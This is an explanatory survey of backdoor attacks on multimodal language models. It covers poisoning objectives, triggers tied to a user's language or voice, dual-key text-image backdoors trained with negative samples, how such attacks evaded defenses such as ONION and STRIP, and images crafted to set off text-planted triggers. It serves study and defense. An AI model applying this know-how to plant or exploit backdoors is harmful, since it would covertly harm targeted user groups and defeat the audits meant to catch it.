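# Backdoor attacks on multimodal models and their targeting of specific user groups

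## What a backdoor is and how it can single out a group of users

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model behave as an attacker has chosen whenever a certain feature appears in the input. That feature is called the trigger, and the resulting behavior is called the payload. The model works as its owner expects on all other input, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers mostly install backdoors by poisoning the training data, which means adding or altering examples so that the model learns the hidden rule along with its normal task.

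Research on backdoors began with image classifiers. The first such attack, BadNets, dates to 2017, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to give the new label to any image with the patch. Researchers then attacked text models, using odd words or phrases as triggers. Many current systems are multimodal models, which handle more than one modality, or kind of input. They are usually language models that take images or sound as well as text. Each modality gives an attacker another place to put a trigger. Pictures and recordings also contain details about people, such as a face or an accent, that typed text mostly lacks, and an attacker can use those details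 to harm only some users.

### A small example, and two attacks that resemble it

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is Quito" when asking for the capital of Peru, and the normal model still answers Lima. Khilar then put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changed their answers to agree with the user's suggestion. After this training, the model still answers Lima to the plain question but answers Quito when the phrase comes first. The phrase is the trigger, agreement with a wrong suggestion is the payload, and the altered training examples are the poisoning. A tester is very unlikely to guess the phrase, because it is four tokens (word pieces) long and the vocabulary of 49,152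 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

Payloads vary a good deal. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that take images and text, sorts them into five types:

- refusing to answer;
- adding the attacker's text to an otherwise normal answer;
- dropping the model's safety limits;
- calling one thing in a picture by another's name;
- treating every triggered picture as if it were one particular image.

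An adversarial input can look much like a backdoor from the outside. The attacker modifies an input to make the model misbehave, exploiting a weakness that training left by accident, but does not tamper with the model itself. Prompt injection also works on an intact model. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, traces the problem to a technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Both attacks require the attacker to get something into the input each time, whereas a backdoor requires earlier access to the training data or the model and may require none later. If a clean copy of the model exists, running the suspicious input through it helps to distinguish these attacks, because a backdoor's trigger should have no special effect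 there, while an injected instruction may work just as well.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the desired ones. To plant a backdoor, the attacker arranges for the loss to have two terms. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, give the standard form for text. For a model that takes an image *v* and a question *q* it becomes

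$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{\text{clean data}}-\log p_\theta(a\mid v,q)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{triggered data}}-\log p_\theta(a^{*}\mid \tau(v,q))
$$

Here *a* is the right answer, *a*\* is the attacker's answer, τ(*v*, *q*) is the input with the trigger added, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to an answer. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a loss, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The clean term is small only if the model still answers ordinary questions correctly, and the triggered term is small only if it gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. To make both terms small, the model must distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, so it learns to detect the trigger without being explicitly programmed to do so.

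The weight λ depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset can choose the examples and their number, but λ stays at 1 because the training procedure treats every example alike. An attacker who runs the training can raise λ or rewrite the loss. Adding examples is often enough for the attack to succeed. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, poisoning about 1% of the data gave success rates above 90% on most tasks when the trigger included text.

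This formula does not refer to the user. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) points out that the standard objective ties the trigger to the same response whatever the user's demographic group. To target a group, an attacker has to either choose a trigger that the group's members supply or change the objective.

### How a multimodal model is put together

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, explain the usual design with a photograph of cats and the question "What are those?"

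1. An encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), with each vector describing a patch of the image.
2. A connector, which many papers call a projector, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words.
3. The language model receives the image vectors and the vectors for the question as a single sequence, and produces the answer "two cats".

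After the second step, the language model processes all the vectors the same way, whether they came from pixels or words. Because they share one space, the model can reason about a picture in language, but a backdoor planted through one modality may also respond to input from another.

Models differ in how they connect the image encoder to the language model. Among the designs listed in *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026), LLaVA uses a small projection layer, BLIP-2 uses a module called a Q-Former, and Flamingo passes image information into the language model through cross-attention. Wang and colleagues count about 428 million parameters in the encoder of one version of LLaVA, about 70 million in the connecting layers, and 7 billion in the language model. Developers typically freeze the encoder and train the connecting layers, so an attacker can also alter those layers with little compute.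 The frozen parts of a downloaded model could still contain a backdoor, since whoever released it may have trained them. *BackdoorVLM* found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) could plant a backdoor through almost any major component.

Models that take sound as input have the same design, with a speech encoder. Many voice products instead use two models in sequence, one to transcribe the speech and a text-only language model to act on the transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) showed that the transcribing model's encoder retains enough of the speaker's identity to support a backdoor. A compromised transcriber can thus change the text for one speaker before the language model receives it.

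### Three numbers for judging a backdoor

Papers use different names for the measurements, but most of them reduce to these:

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears.
- False-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the full trigger on which the payload appears anyway.
- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

An attacker wants a high success rate, a false-trigger rate near zero and unchanged clean accuracy. One *BackdoorVLM* test on LLaVA-1.5 comes close to that. With a text trigger and a refusal as the payload, the success rate was 100%, the false-trigger rate was 0%, and the model scored 75.2 on ordinary questions about images, compared with 76.7 for the original model. With a small image patch as the trigger, at a similar poisoning rate, the model did not learn the backdoor at all, and the success rate was 0%.

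A backdoor's success rate is hard to interpret without its false-trigger rate, which measures how often the payload appears without the trigger. When the payload was compliance with harmful requests, the backdoored model complied 32.3% of the time with the patch trigger and 26.1% of the time without it. The original model, which had no backdoor, complied 35.6% of the time, so the 32.3% rate alone does not show that the backdoor partly worked.

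The false-trigger rate in turn depends on which untriggered inputs the researchers try. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines it over clean inputs. Near misses, which resemble the trigger without matching it, are a harder test. Microsoft researchers found that one backdoor often responds to several of these "fuzzy" triggers, according to TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it*. Cheng and colleagues use the false-trigger rate for triggers made of several parts, where the attacker risks one part alone setting off the payload. For a backdoor aimed at a group, near misses are people outside the group who resemble its members, such as speakers of a related language or someone with a similar voice.

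### Who supplies the trigger

With a conventional trigger, the attacker cannot choose the victims, because anyone who enters the trigger activates the backdoor. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared twelve earlier attacks on language models, with triggers ranging from single characters to writing styles, and judged that none could attack a specific group of people. Their own attack uses a language as the trigger. If that language is German, people who write in German get biased answers, while those who write in English, French or Chinese get normal ones.

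A group-linked trigger is a feature that members of a group supply themselves in normal use, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in service. A voice can be such a trigger, in which case the group may be a single person. In the setting that Krčo and colleagues study, the attacker needs some public recordings of the victim's voice to train the backdoor, which then activates when the victim speaks to the finished model. The attacker cannot see or influence what the victim says to it.

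A group-conditioned trigger, by contrast, is one that someone has to add to the input and that changes the result only for members of one group. The term comes from *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024), whose running example is a filter for toxic comments. The filter treats comments about different religions equally well until a trigger phrase appears. With the phrase, toxic comments about the target religion pass as harmless, while comments about other religions still get the right label. Luo and Shu build the multimodal version, with the trigger in both the image and the question. Their objective has two parts for inputs with the trigger. One trains the model to give the attacker's answer for the target group, and the other trains it to keep the correct answer for everyone else, so the model has to recognize both the trigger and the group. "Group" here often has a slightly different sense,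 meaning the people the input is about, such as the subject of a comment, who may not be the ones using the service.

The distinction matters most for testing. A group-conditioned backdoor can pass a fairness audit in which every group is well represented, because the model treats the groups alike when the added trigger is absent. A group-linked backdoor would fail the same audit if the audit reports that group's results separately. An overall average could hide the failure. If the group makes up 2% of the test inputs and the payload ruins 90% of its answers, overall accuracy falls by at most 1.8 percentage points. Group-linked backdoors are harder to filter out, however. A filter can in principle find and delete an added phrase or patch, but it cannot delete the user's language without deleting the question.

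Group-linked triggers also do not fit the usual definitions well. The NIST glossary requires a trigger to be rare in normal operation, so that it does not disrupt the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious. German is common, so a German trigger stays hidden only as long as the people who check the model rarely use German. NIST also describes subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's results for a whole category of inputs without adding any pattern to them. Language and voice triggers could reasonably be classed as subpopulation poisoning, but the researchers who study them call them backdoors because they have the same structure: a recognizable condition in the input, a payload chosen by the attacker, and normal behavior otherwise.

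### How selective a backdoor can be

A high success rate does not by itself make a backdoor selective. Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 20,000 belong to the target group, and that each user sends one input. The backdoor fires for 90% of the group and for 1% of everyone else. It hits 18,000 members and 9,800 other people, so about 65% of those it hits are in the group. In general, if *p* is the group's share of users, *s* the rate at which the backdoor fires for members and *f* the rate for everyone else, then

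$$
\text{members' share of those hit}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}
$$

With the two rates held at 90% and 1%, the share drops quickly as the group gets smaller.

| Group members among 1,000,000 users | Members hit | Others hit | Members' share of those hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |
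| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of other people hit hardly changes, because nearly everyone is outside the group in every row but the top one. To keep the share at 65% with a group of 100, the attacker would need a false-trigger rate of about 1 in 20,000. Members of a small group are no safer, since in every row a member is 90 times as likely to be hit as anyone else. But in the bottom rows most complaints come from outside the group, so an investigator who starts from complaints will see the pattern only by comparing rates.

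On Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, Krčo and colleagues report a success rate of 90.2% for one target voice and a false-trigger rate of 1.7% on other speakers. With these measured rates, about 52% of the people hit in the example with 20,000 members would belong to the group. The 1.7% is uncertain, though. It averages three training runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so almost all the false triggers must have come from one run, and the test used only 80 clips. Even zero hits in 80 clips would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. On three larger speech benchmarks, the same model produced no false triggers. An audio language model in the same study did much worse, with a 77.4% success rate and false triggers on 26% of one benchmark's recordings. At those rates, only about 6% of the people hit would belong to the group.

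Two complications lower the share further. A group-linked trigger is a proxy for membership, and some members will not supply it. If 70% of the group writes to the service in the trigger language, a 90% success rate reaches only 63% of the group, and outsiders who write in that language also get the payload. The rates also apply to single inputs, but people use a service more than once. Someone with a 1% chance of a false trigger on each of 100 independent inputs has a 63% chance of at least one. Real errors are less evenly spread. Krčo and colleagues found that false triggers often came from a few voices, and in that case fewer outsiders are hit, but they are hit repeatedly.

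The same formula applies to a group-conditioned trigger, but only for inputs that carry the trigger. Here *p* is the group's share of those inputs, and *f* is the rate at which the payload appears for triggered inputs from outside the group. Whoever adds the trigger can also raise *p* by adding it mostly to inputs that concern the group.

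## One backdoor split between text and image

An attacker can reduce false triggers by requiring two features at once. Researchers call these features keys, and they train the model to produce the payload only when every key is present. If two keys each turn up by chance in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, independently of each other, both turn up together in about 1 of every 1,000,000. With a multimodal model, the attacker can put one key in the text and the other in the image. In experiments, however, the text key often sets off the backdoor by itself, while the image key almost never does.

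### Early two-key attacks

In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) split a backdoor between text and image in models that answer questions about pictures. One key was a word at the start of the question, and the other was a small patch in the middle of the picture. In their main example, the model answered "wallet" to any question when both keys were present. They imagined a software agent that buys and sells used cars, and someone who knew the keys using such a backdoor in it to commit fraud.

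Training only on examples with both keys did not produce this behavior. The word alone was enough to predict the attacker's answer in the training data, so the model usually learned to respond to the word regardless of the patch. The researchers therefore put both keys and the attacker's answer in only a third of the poisoned examples. The rest had just the word or just the patch, in equal numbers, and kept the correct answer.

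This helped, but not enough when the patch was a plain colored square. On average, the word alone still triggered the backdoor on almost 30% of questions, compared with under 0.3% for the patch alone. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to "signal clarity". A word always reaches the model as the same token, but the picture first passes through an object detector that wasn't trained to notice the patch and may distort or drop it. They then designed patches to provoke a strong response from the detector. With the best of these and 1% of the training data poisoned, the success rate was 98.3%, and the word alone triggered the backdoor on only 1.1% of questions.

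### Positive and negative samples

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to large language models. They developed the attack mainly on text tasks and then applied the same method to tasks with images. A prompt often has distinct parts, and the Composite Backdoor Attack puts one trigger key in each. In a text task, the parts may be an instruction ("Detect the hatefulness of the tweet") and an input (the tweet). In an image task, the question serves as the instruction and the picture as the input. The researchers assume that the attacker is a company or developer that trains and releases a model, and so controls both the data and the training.

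The training data has three components:

- clean examples, with no keys and the correct answer;
- positive samples, with all the keys and the attacker's answer;
- negative samples, with some of the keys but not all, and the correct answer.

If *x* is a clean prompt, *x*<sub>+</sub> the prompt with all the keys and *x*<sub>−</sub> the prompt with only some of them, the training objective is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a^{*}\mid x_{+})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid x_{-})\big]
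$$

where *a* and *a*\* are again the correct answer and the attacker's, and 𝔼 stands for the average over a set of examples. The first two terms are those of an ordinary backdoor. A model could make both of them small by detecting just one key, since no clean example contains it. The third term removes this shortcut, because a model that reacts to one key gets the negative samples wrong.

The number of types of negative sample grows quickly with the number of keys. Each of *n* keys can be present or absent, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Excluding the clean prompt, which has no keys, and the positive sample, which has all of them, leaves 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 types, or 2 for two keys, 6 for three and 14 for four. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a three-key case in a model that controls a robot. The keys are a changed starting position, a pattern in the camera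 image and a marker in the instruction, and the training data includes all six partial combinations.

Negative samples also make the attack easier to notice in the data. Huang and colleagues count only positive samples in their poisoning rates, and by default they make each negative type as large as the positive set. At a stated rate of 10%, the altered examples in an image task equal 30% of the original dataset's size. Using fewer negatives can cause more false triggers. In one text experiment with a positive rate of 3%, halving the negatives raised the false-trigger rate for the instruction key alone from about 3% to 35%.

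### Why text tasks needed more negative samples

The count of 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 assumes that each key can appear in only one part of the prompt. This holds for a patch and a word, since the patch cannot go into the question and the attack never puts the word into the picture. In a text task, both keys are words and both parts of the prompt are text, so a key can also appear in the wrong part. Each key can be absent, in the instruction, or in the input, which gives nine arrangements. Excluding the clean one and the correct one leaves seven. With three keys and three parts, the same reasoning gives 4³ − 2 = 62.

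Huang and colleagues measured what happens when the training data leaves out some of these arrangements. The model had to name the emotion in a sentence, and the backdoor's target answer was "joy". The table gives the percentage of inputs on which LLaMA-7B answered "joy" at a poisoning rate of 10%. The rows without the full trigger exclude sentences whose correct answer is "joy".

| Keys in the test input | Positive samples only | With the two single-key negative types | With three more types for misplaced keys |
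|---|---|---|---|
| Both, each in its own part (full trigger) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Instruction key alone | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Input key alone | 100.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2 | 44.3 | 1.4 |
| Both in the input | 100.0 | 22.6 | 1.7 |
| Both, with their places swapped | 94.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Without negatives, the model learned to react to the input key alone. Adding the two types of single-key negative corrected that, but the model still often reacted when both words appeared in the same part, although the training data never placed them there together. It had learned to detect the two words, but their position had little effect. Three more types of negative brought every false-trigger rate below 2%. A clean model answers "joy" by mistake on 2% to 3% of such inputs, so by this measure the backdoor had no detectable false triggers left.

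### Results with images

For the image tasks, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-13B on 80,000 examples from each of two datasets, the conversations about pictures used to train LLaVA and VQAv2, a collection of short questions about pictures. The image key was a red square in the center of the picture, and the text key was the word "perhaps" somewhere in the question. The payload was the answer "nothing" on VQAv2 and, on the LLaVA data, an instruction to the user at the end of the answer to click a malicious link.

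At a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate was above 92% for both models on both datasets. False-trigger rates stayed below 10%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1.2 points. Lower poisoning rates made the backdoor less precise. For LLaMA-7B on VQAv2, raising the rate from 1% to 5% mainly reduced false triggers from the word alone, which fell from 21.9% to 6.0%, while the success rate rose from 89.0% to 95.7%.

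Huang and colleagues measured clean accuracy for the LLaVA data with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that contains no pictures, so the result does not show whether the model still described pictures well. The VQAv2 figure does come from questions about pictures.

The false-trigger rates overstate how often ordinary users would see the payload, because every input in that test contained one of the keys. If 1 in 100 ordinary questions contains "perhaps", then at a rate of 6% the payload appears in about 6 of every 10,000 questions. An attacker can lower this further by choosing a rarer word.

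As in the earlier two-key attack, nearly all the false triggers came from the text. The red square alone had a false-trigger rate near 0% throughout, while the rate for the word alone sometimes exceeded 60%. A backdoor with a rate that high is close to an ordinary text backdoor, because a tester who found the word could often set it off without knowing about the square.

### Does the text key win because it has meaning?

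Huang and colleagues suggested that the word had the advantage because it means something to a language model, while a red square does not. If so, a meaningless word should be a much weaker trigger. *BackdoorVLM* allows a check of this, although it does not include the Composite Backdoor Attack. The benchmark compares twelve attacks, three with text triggers, five with image triggers and four with both. It runs them on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and mixes the poisoned examples into 20,000 clean ones. The main experiments train the connector and the language model but keep the image encoder frozen.

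These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1% of the data poisoned:

| Trigger | Refusal | Attacker's text added | Safety limits dropped | Object misnamed | Picture treated as another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 | 98.4 |
| Small patch of noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
| Faint cartoon over the whole picture | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
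| Made-up word and patch of noise | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 77.5 | 98.7 |

A text trigger evidently does not need a meaning to be effective, since the made-up word was nearly perfect on four of the five payloads. Another attack, which used an ordinary English sentence as its trigger, matched the made-up word on two of those four payloads on LLaVA-1.5 and beat it by at most 1.3 points on the other two. It did worse on the misnaming task, with 53.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and 18.2% on Qwen2.5-VL.

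The evidence is mixed on whether meaning helps an image trigger. The faint cartoon worked well, at least on LLaVA-1.5, while a faint wave pattern that also covered the whole picture mostly failed, but the two differ in more than meaning. Walmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that patches cut from photographs of real objects often did worse than plain colored squares.

Image triggers can also work well when the model sees enough poisoned examples. With 5% of the data poisoned, the patch of noise made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 99.0% of the time, compared with 0% at the lower rate.

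### What the model can see

A different explanation is that the image key barely reaches the language model. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied OpenFlamingo, whose image encoder stays frozen during fine-tuning. They found that the encoder gave nearly the same vectors for a picture with or without an ordinary patch, so the model had to learn different answers to almost identical inputs. They then designed a patch that moves the vectors away from those of clean pictures, and reached a success rate of 99.8% with only 116 poisoned examples.

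*BackdoorVLM* tests this idea by repeating the combined attacks with negative samples like those of Huang and colleagues. For every example with both keys, it adds one with only the text key and one with only the image key. The results below are for refusals by LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

| Combined trigger | Negative samples | Text key alone | Image key alone | Both keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word and patch of noise | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
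| Made-up word and patch of noise | Yes | 79.1 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| VL-Trojan | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| VL-Trojan | Yes | 9.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 |

With the patch of noise, the negative samples lowered both rates. A model that cannot detect the patch would behave this way, because the word it can detect is paired equally often with a refusal and with a normal answer. With VL-Trojan's patch, the model separated the two cases almost completely. The attacks also differ in their words and in where they place the patch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the patch's visibility. With negative samples, Qwen2.5-VL could use even the patch of noise, refusing 93.6% of the time with both keys and 9.8% of the time with the word alone.

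A patch can still work when the encoder is frozen. With 5% poisoning and only the language model trained, the patch caused refusals 99.6% of the time. Freezing the encoder made more difference when the payload depended on vision. An attack meant to make the model treat every picture as one particular image succeeded 45.7% of the time when only the language model was trained, compared with 85.6% when only the encoder was trained.

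### Competition between the keys

*When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures according to written instructions, an image key that works by itself stops working when a text key is added, which poor visibility cannot explain. The backdoor made the model output a picture of a cat instead of the edited photograph. When the model was trained with only an image key, the backdoor succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, depending on the key. With only a text key, it succeeded 99.6% of the time.

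They then trained with both and measured how much each key contributed. Let *v*(*S*) be the extent to which the model's output resembles the attacker's picture more than the normal output when the keys in the set *S* are present. The contribution of the image key is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds when the text key is already there:

$$
\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{image})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{text})\big]
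$$

The formula for the text key is the same with the roles swapped. Across 18 combinations of keys and training settings, the text key's contribution ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the image key's from 0.004 to 0.14. In half of the settings, the training data included examples that paired the image key alone with the attacker's picture, but the image key still contributed little.

Wang and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that the text key gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, so once the model has learned it, the loss on examples with both keys is already small and training does little to teach the image key. The second is that the model discards fine visual detail when it combines the modalities. A result in *BackdoorVLM* fits the first hypothesis. Over five passes through the training data, LLaVA-1.5 learned to recognize the patch of noise for several payloads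 when the patch was the only trigger. When the training examples also contained the made-up word, the success rate of the patch alone stayed near zero.

Models may also favor text even without a backdoor. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that when a text and a picture disagree, models, especially open ones, tend to follow the text. *When Language Overrules* (2025) measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input. The last two layers of LLaVA-1.5 gave 72% of their attention to about 117 text tokens and 28% to 576 image tokens. But this preference depends on the task. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models evidence that contradicted what they had learned in training, and the models often followed pictures more readily than text.

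A model's normal sensitivity to text or images is a poor guide to which trigger it will learn. *FlowHijack* (2026) examined π0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Small changes to the instruction hardly affected the robot, so the researchers concluded that the model would probably ignore a text trigger. *AttackVLA* (2025) trained text and visual triggers into three robot-control models, including a close relative of π0. In that relative, the text trigger produced the attacker's chosen movements in 55.0% of trials and the visual trigger in 41.5%. Averaged over the three models, the rates were 66.7% for text, 46.2% for the visual trigger and 58.4% for both together, so combining the triggers was less effective than using text alone.

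The evidence thus favors the explanation that the text key is easier to learn. A word has the same form every time, so the model learns it first, and training then does little to teach it anything harder unless the data includes negative samples. This affects how well an attacker could single out a group. Suppose the image key were a type of identity card that identifies the group, and the text key were a common word. A badly trained backdoor would affect anyone who used the word, whatever card they had. To target only the group, the attacker would need negative samples that pair the same word with other types of card, and an image feature that the encoder represents clearly.

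### Defenses that the attack evaded

Huang and colleagues tested three defenses that examine inputs while the model is in use, two of them for text. ONION removes words if a sentence is much more probable without them according to a language model, on the theory that inserted triggers read unnaturally. It removed none of the instruction keys and 12.1% of the input keys, which were common words. IMBERT removes words to which the attacked model gives unusual attention, but the attack's success rate stayed above 95%.

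Splitting the keys also made them less noticeable, but only to a filter that checks each part of the prompt separately. On the hate-speech task, adding one key to the instruction raised its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by about 374, while adding both raised it by 783. Across the whole prompt, perplexity rose by 27 with split keys and by 24 to 25 with both keys in one part, so splitting them gave no advantage. A defender can therefore remove much of the benefit by checking the full prompt, although keys that are common words would still be hard to spot.

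For images, they adapted STRIP, a defense that blends other pictures into the one being tested. If a backdoor controls the answer, it should stay the same whatever is blended in, while the answer to a clean picture should change. They blended each picture with 100 others and left the question unchanged. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs, the method caught fewer than 30% of backdoored ones.

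The likely reason is that answers to clean inputs were stable too. A model asked about the weather in a picture tends to keep its original answer even after someone blends in pictures with no weather in them, because the question itself suggests what to say. Huang and colleagues proposed blending in pictures that relate to the question. Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, made the more basic objection that methods of this type examine one modality at a time and so will miss a trigger split across two.

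Sur and colleagues had published a defense designed for multimodal backdoors two months before Huang and colleagues wrote that none existed. Their method examines a model before use and needs no inputs that contain the trigger. For each answer the model can give, it searches for a word and a change to the image features that together push many clean inputs toward that answer. If the search succeeds unusually well for one answer, the model probably has a backdoor. On models that Walmer and colleagues had built, the method scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for methods that searched only one modality. The method does not carry over directly to the models that Huang and colleagues attacked, because those write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, as the models in the test do.

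### Keys that users supply themselves

A text key can be a word that people type anyway, whereas someone has to add a red square to a picture. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built such text backdoors with a single key in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*. In their example, a shopper's search contains the word "T-shirt" and the model returns a product that the attacker wants to promote. The success rate depended heavily on how many clean training examples already contained the word, because those examples pair it with the right answer and so act as unplanned negative samples. This backdoor selects people by what they search for, which in the T-shirt example could be anyone.

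Huang and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that an attacker could use a key to target people by who they are. In a translation task, the attacker could make a particular language the instruction key and a particular word the input key, so that the backdoor harms only people who use that language. The instruction key could also be "Siri" or "Alexa", so that the payload appears when the model runs inside a voice assistant and stays hidden elsewhere, including in most tests of the model by itself.

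They tested neither idea, and all their datasets were in English. Later researchers showed that a language alone can work as a trigger, but the two-key version would need its own negative samples, some in the trigger language without the trigger word and some with the word in other languages. Without them, the model could learn only the language and harm everyone who writes in it, or learn only the word and also harm people outside the group.

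## Backdoors planted through one kind of input and triggered by another

A conventional backdoor is triggered by the same kind of input that planted it. If the poisoned examples contained a certain word, someone has to enter that word. Two attacks from 2026 remove this limit. The attacker can poison a model with text alone, or with sound, and later activate the backdoor with a picture. *BackdoorVLM* found that models learn text triggers more easily, but a picture can be easier to slip into someone else's conversation with a model.

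A backdoor can carry over from one modality to another in three senses:

- The attacker reuses a method. Poisoning techniques developed for images also work on sound, for example, but the attacker has to poison the model again, this time with sound.
- The attacker reaches an existing backdoor by a new route. The model already reacts to a word, and the attacker builds a picture that has the same effect.
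- A new system inherits a poisoned part. A developer downloads an encoder or connector that contains a backdoor and builds an otherwise clean system around it.

### Why a picture can have the effect of a word

Since the language model processes picture vectors and word vectors alike, Wang, Yang and colleagues reason in *Under the Skin* that a backdoor that responds to a trigger word's vector τ should respond to τ wherever it comes from. A picture would then activate the backdoor if

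$$
\big[\,C(E(v+\delta))\,\big]_i=\tau\quad\text{for some position } i
$$

Here *v* is the original picture, δ is a small change to its pixels, *E* is the encoder, *C* is the connector, and the brackets select the *i*-th resulting vector. The user's question contains no trigger, and the attacker has not poisoned the encoder, the connector or any training picture.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that such a picture would work exactly as well as the word if the backdoor responds only to a vector's content, not its position or origin, and if someone can run the encoder and connector backward, from a chosen vector to a picture. Real encoders cannot be run backward this way, and there may be no picture that produces τ exactly. In practice, the attacker searches for a change to the pixels that brings some of the picture's vectors close to τ.

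The vectors of ordinary pictures start far from those of words. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares the vectors of image patches with those of words by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For most patches, even the closest words scored only about 0.1 where the vectors enter the language model. By the model's output, the patches often correspond to words that fit them. A photograph of a cat therefore does not enter the model as the vector for "cat", even though pictures and words share a space. The attack forces a picture's vector into a region that normally contains only words.

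Some of what a model learns from text carries over to pictures without being forced to. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on pictures but withheld the names of broader categories, such as "bird" for a robin. The models still recognized those categories in new pictures more often than chance. Models whose language part had no pretraining stayed close to chance.

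A backdoor that depends on meaning might carry over from one kind of input to another in the same way. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the trigger is a mismatch between a picture and the accompanying text. The researchers created the mismatch by changing one modality in training and the other in testing, and one version of the backdoor kept a high success rate on two datasets. However, this trigger is a relation between the two inputs, so a change to either can produce it. A trigger word has no ready counterpart in a picture, so the attacker has to build one.

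### What the attacker needs

The attacker in *Under the Skin* must have the model's parameters and know both the original trigger and its payload. The attacker could be the person who planted a backdoor in a public model or someone who discovered it later, and doesn't have to change the model. If a company keeps its model's parameters secret, the attacker cannot run the search without obtaining a copy.

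The picture is useful to an attacker when someone else writes the question. For example, a user might ask an assistant to describe a photograph from the web, and the attacker controls only the photograph. An attacker who knows the trigger word and can type into the service has little use for the picture, since the word is simpler.

### Testing the idea inside the model

Wang, Yang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 models by fine-tuning them on data that contained no pictures. The models came from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The team made 16 versions of each model, combining four triggers with four payloads: refusals, insults, compliance with harmful requests, and calling every film review negative.

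In most of their experiments, the researchers did not alter pictures either. They replaced some of the picture's vectors inside the model with the trigger's. This tests whether the backdoor responds to the vectors but skips the step of finding a picture that produces them.

The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the insult when the researchers asked for a description of an ordinary photograph. In the "vectors in image" columns, they replaced 10% of the photograph's vectors.

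| Model | Made-up word: no trigger | Word in question | Word's vectors in image | Two-word phrase: no trigger | Phrase in question | Phrase's vectors in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B) | 0 | 100 | 21 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
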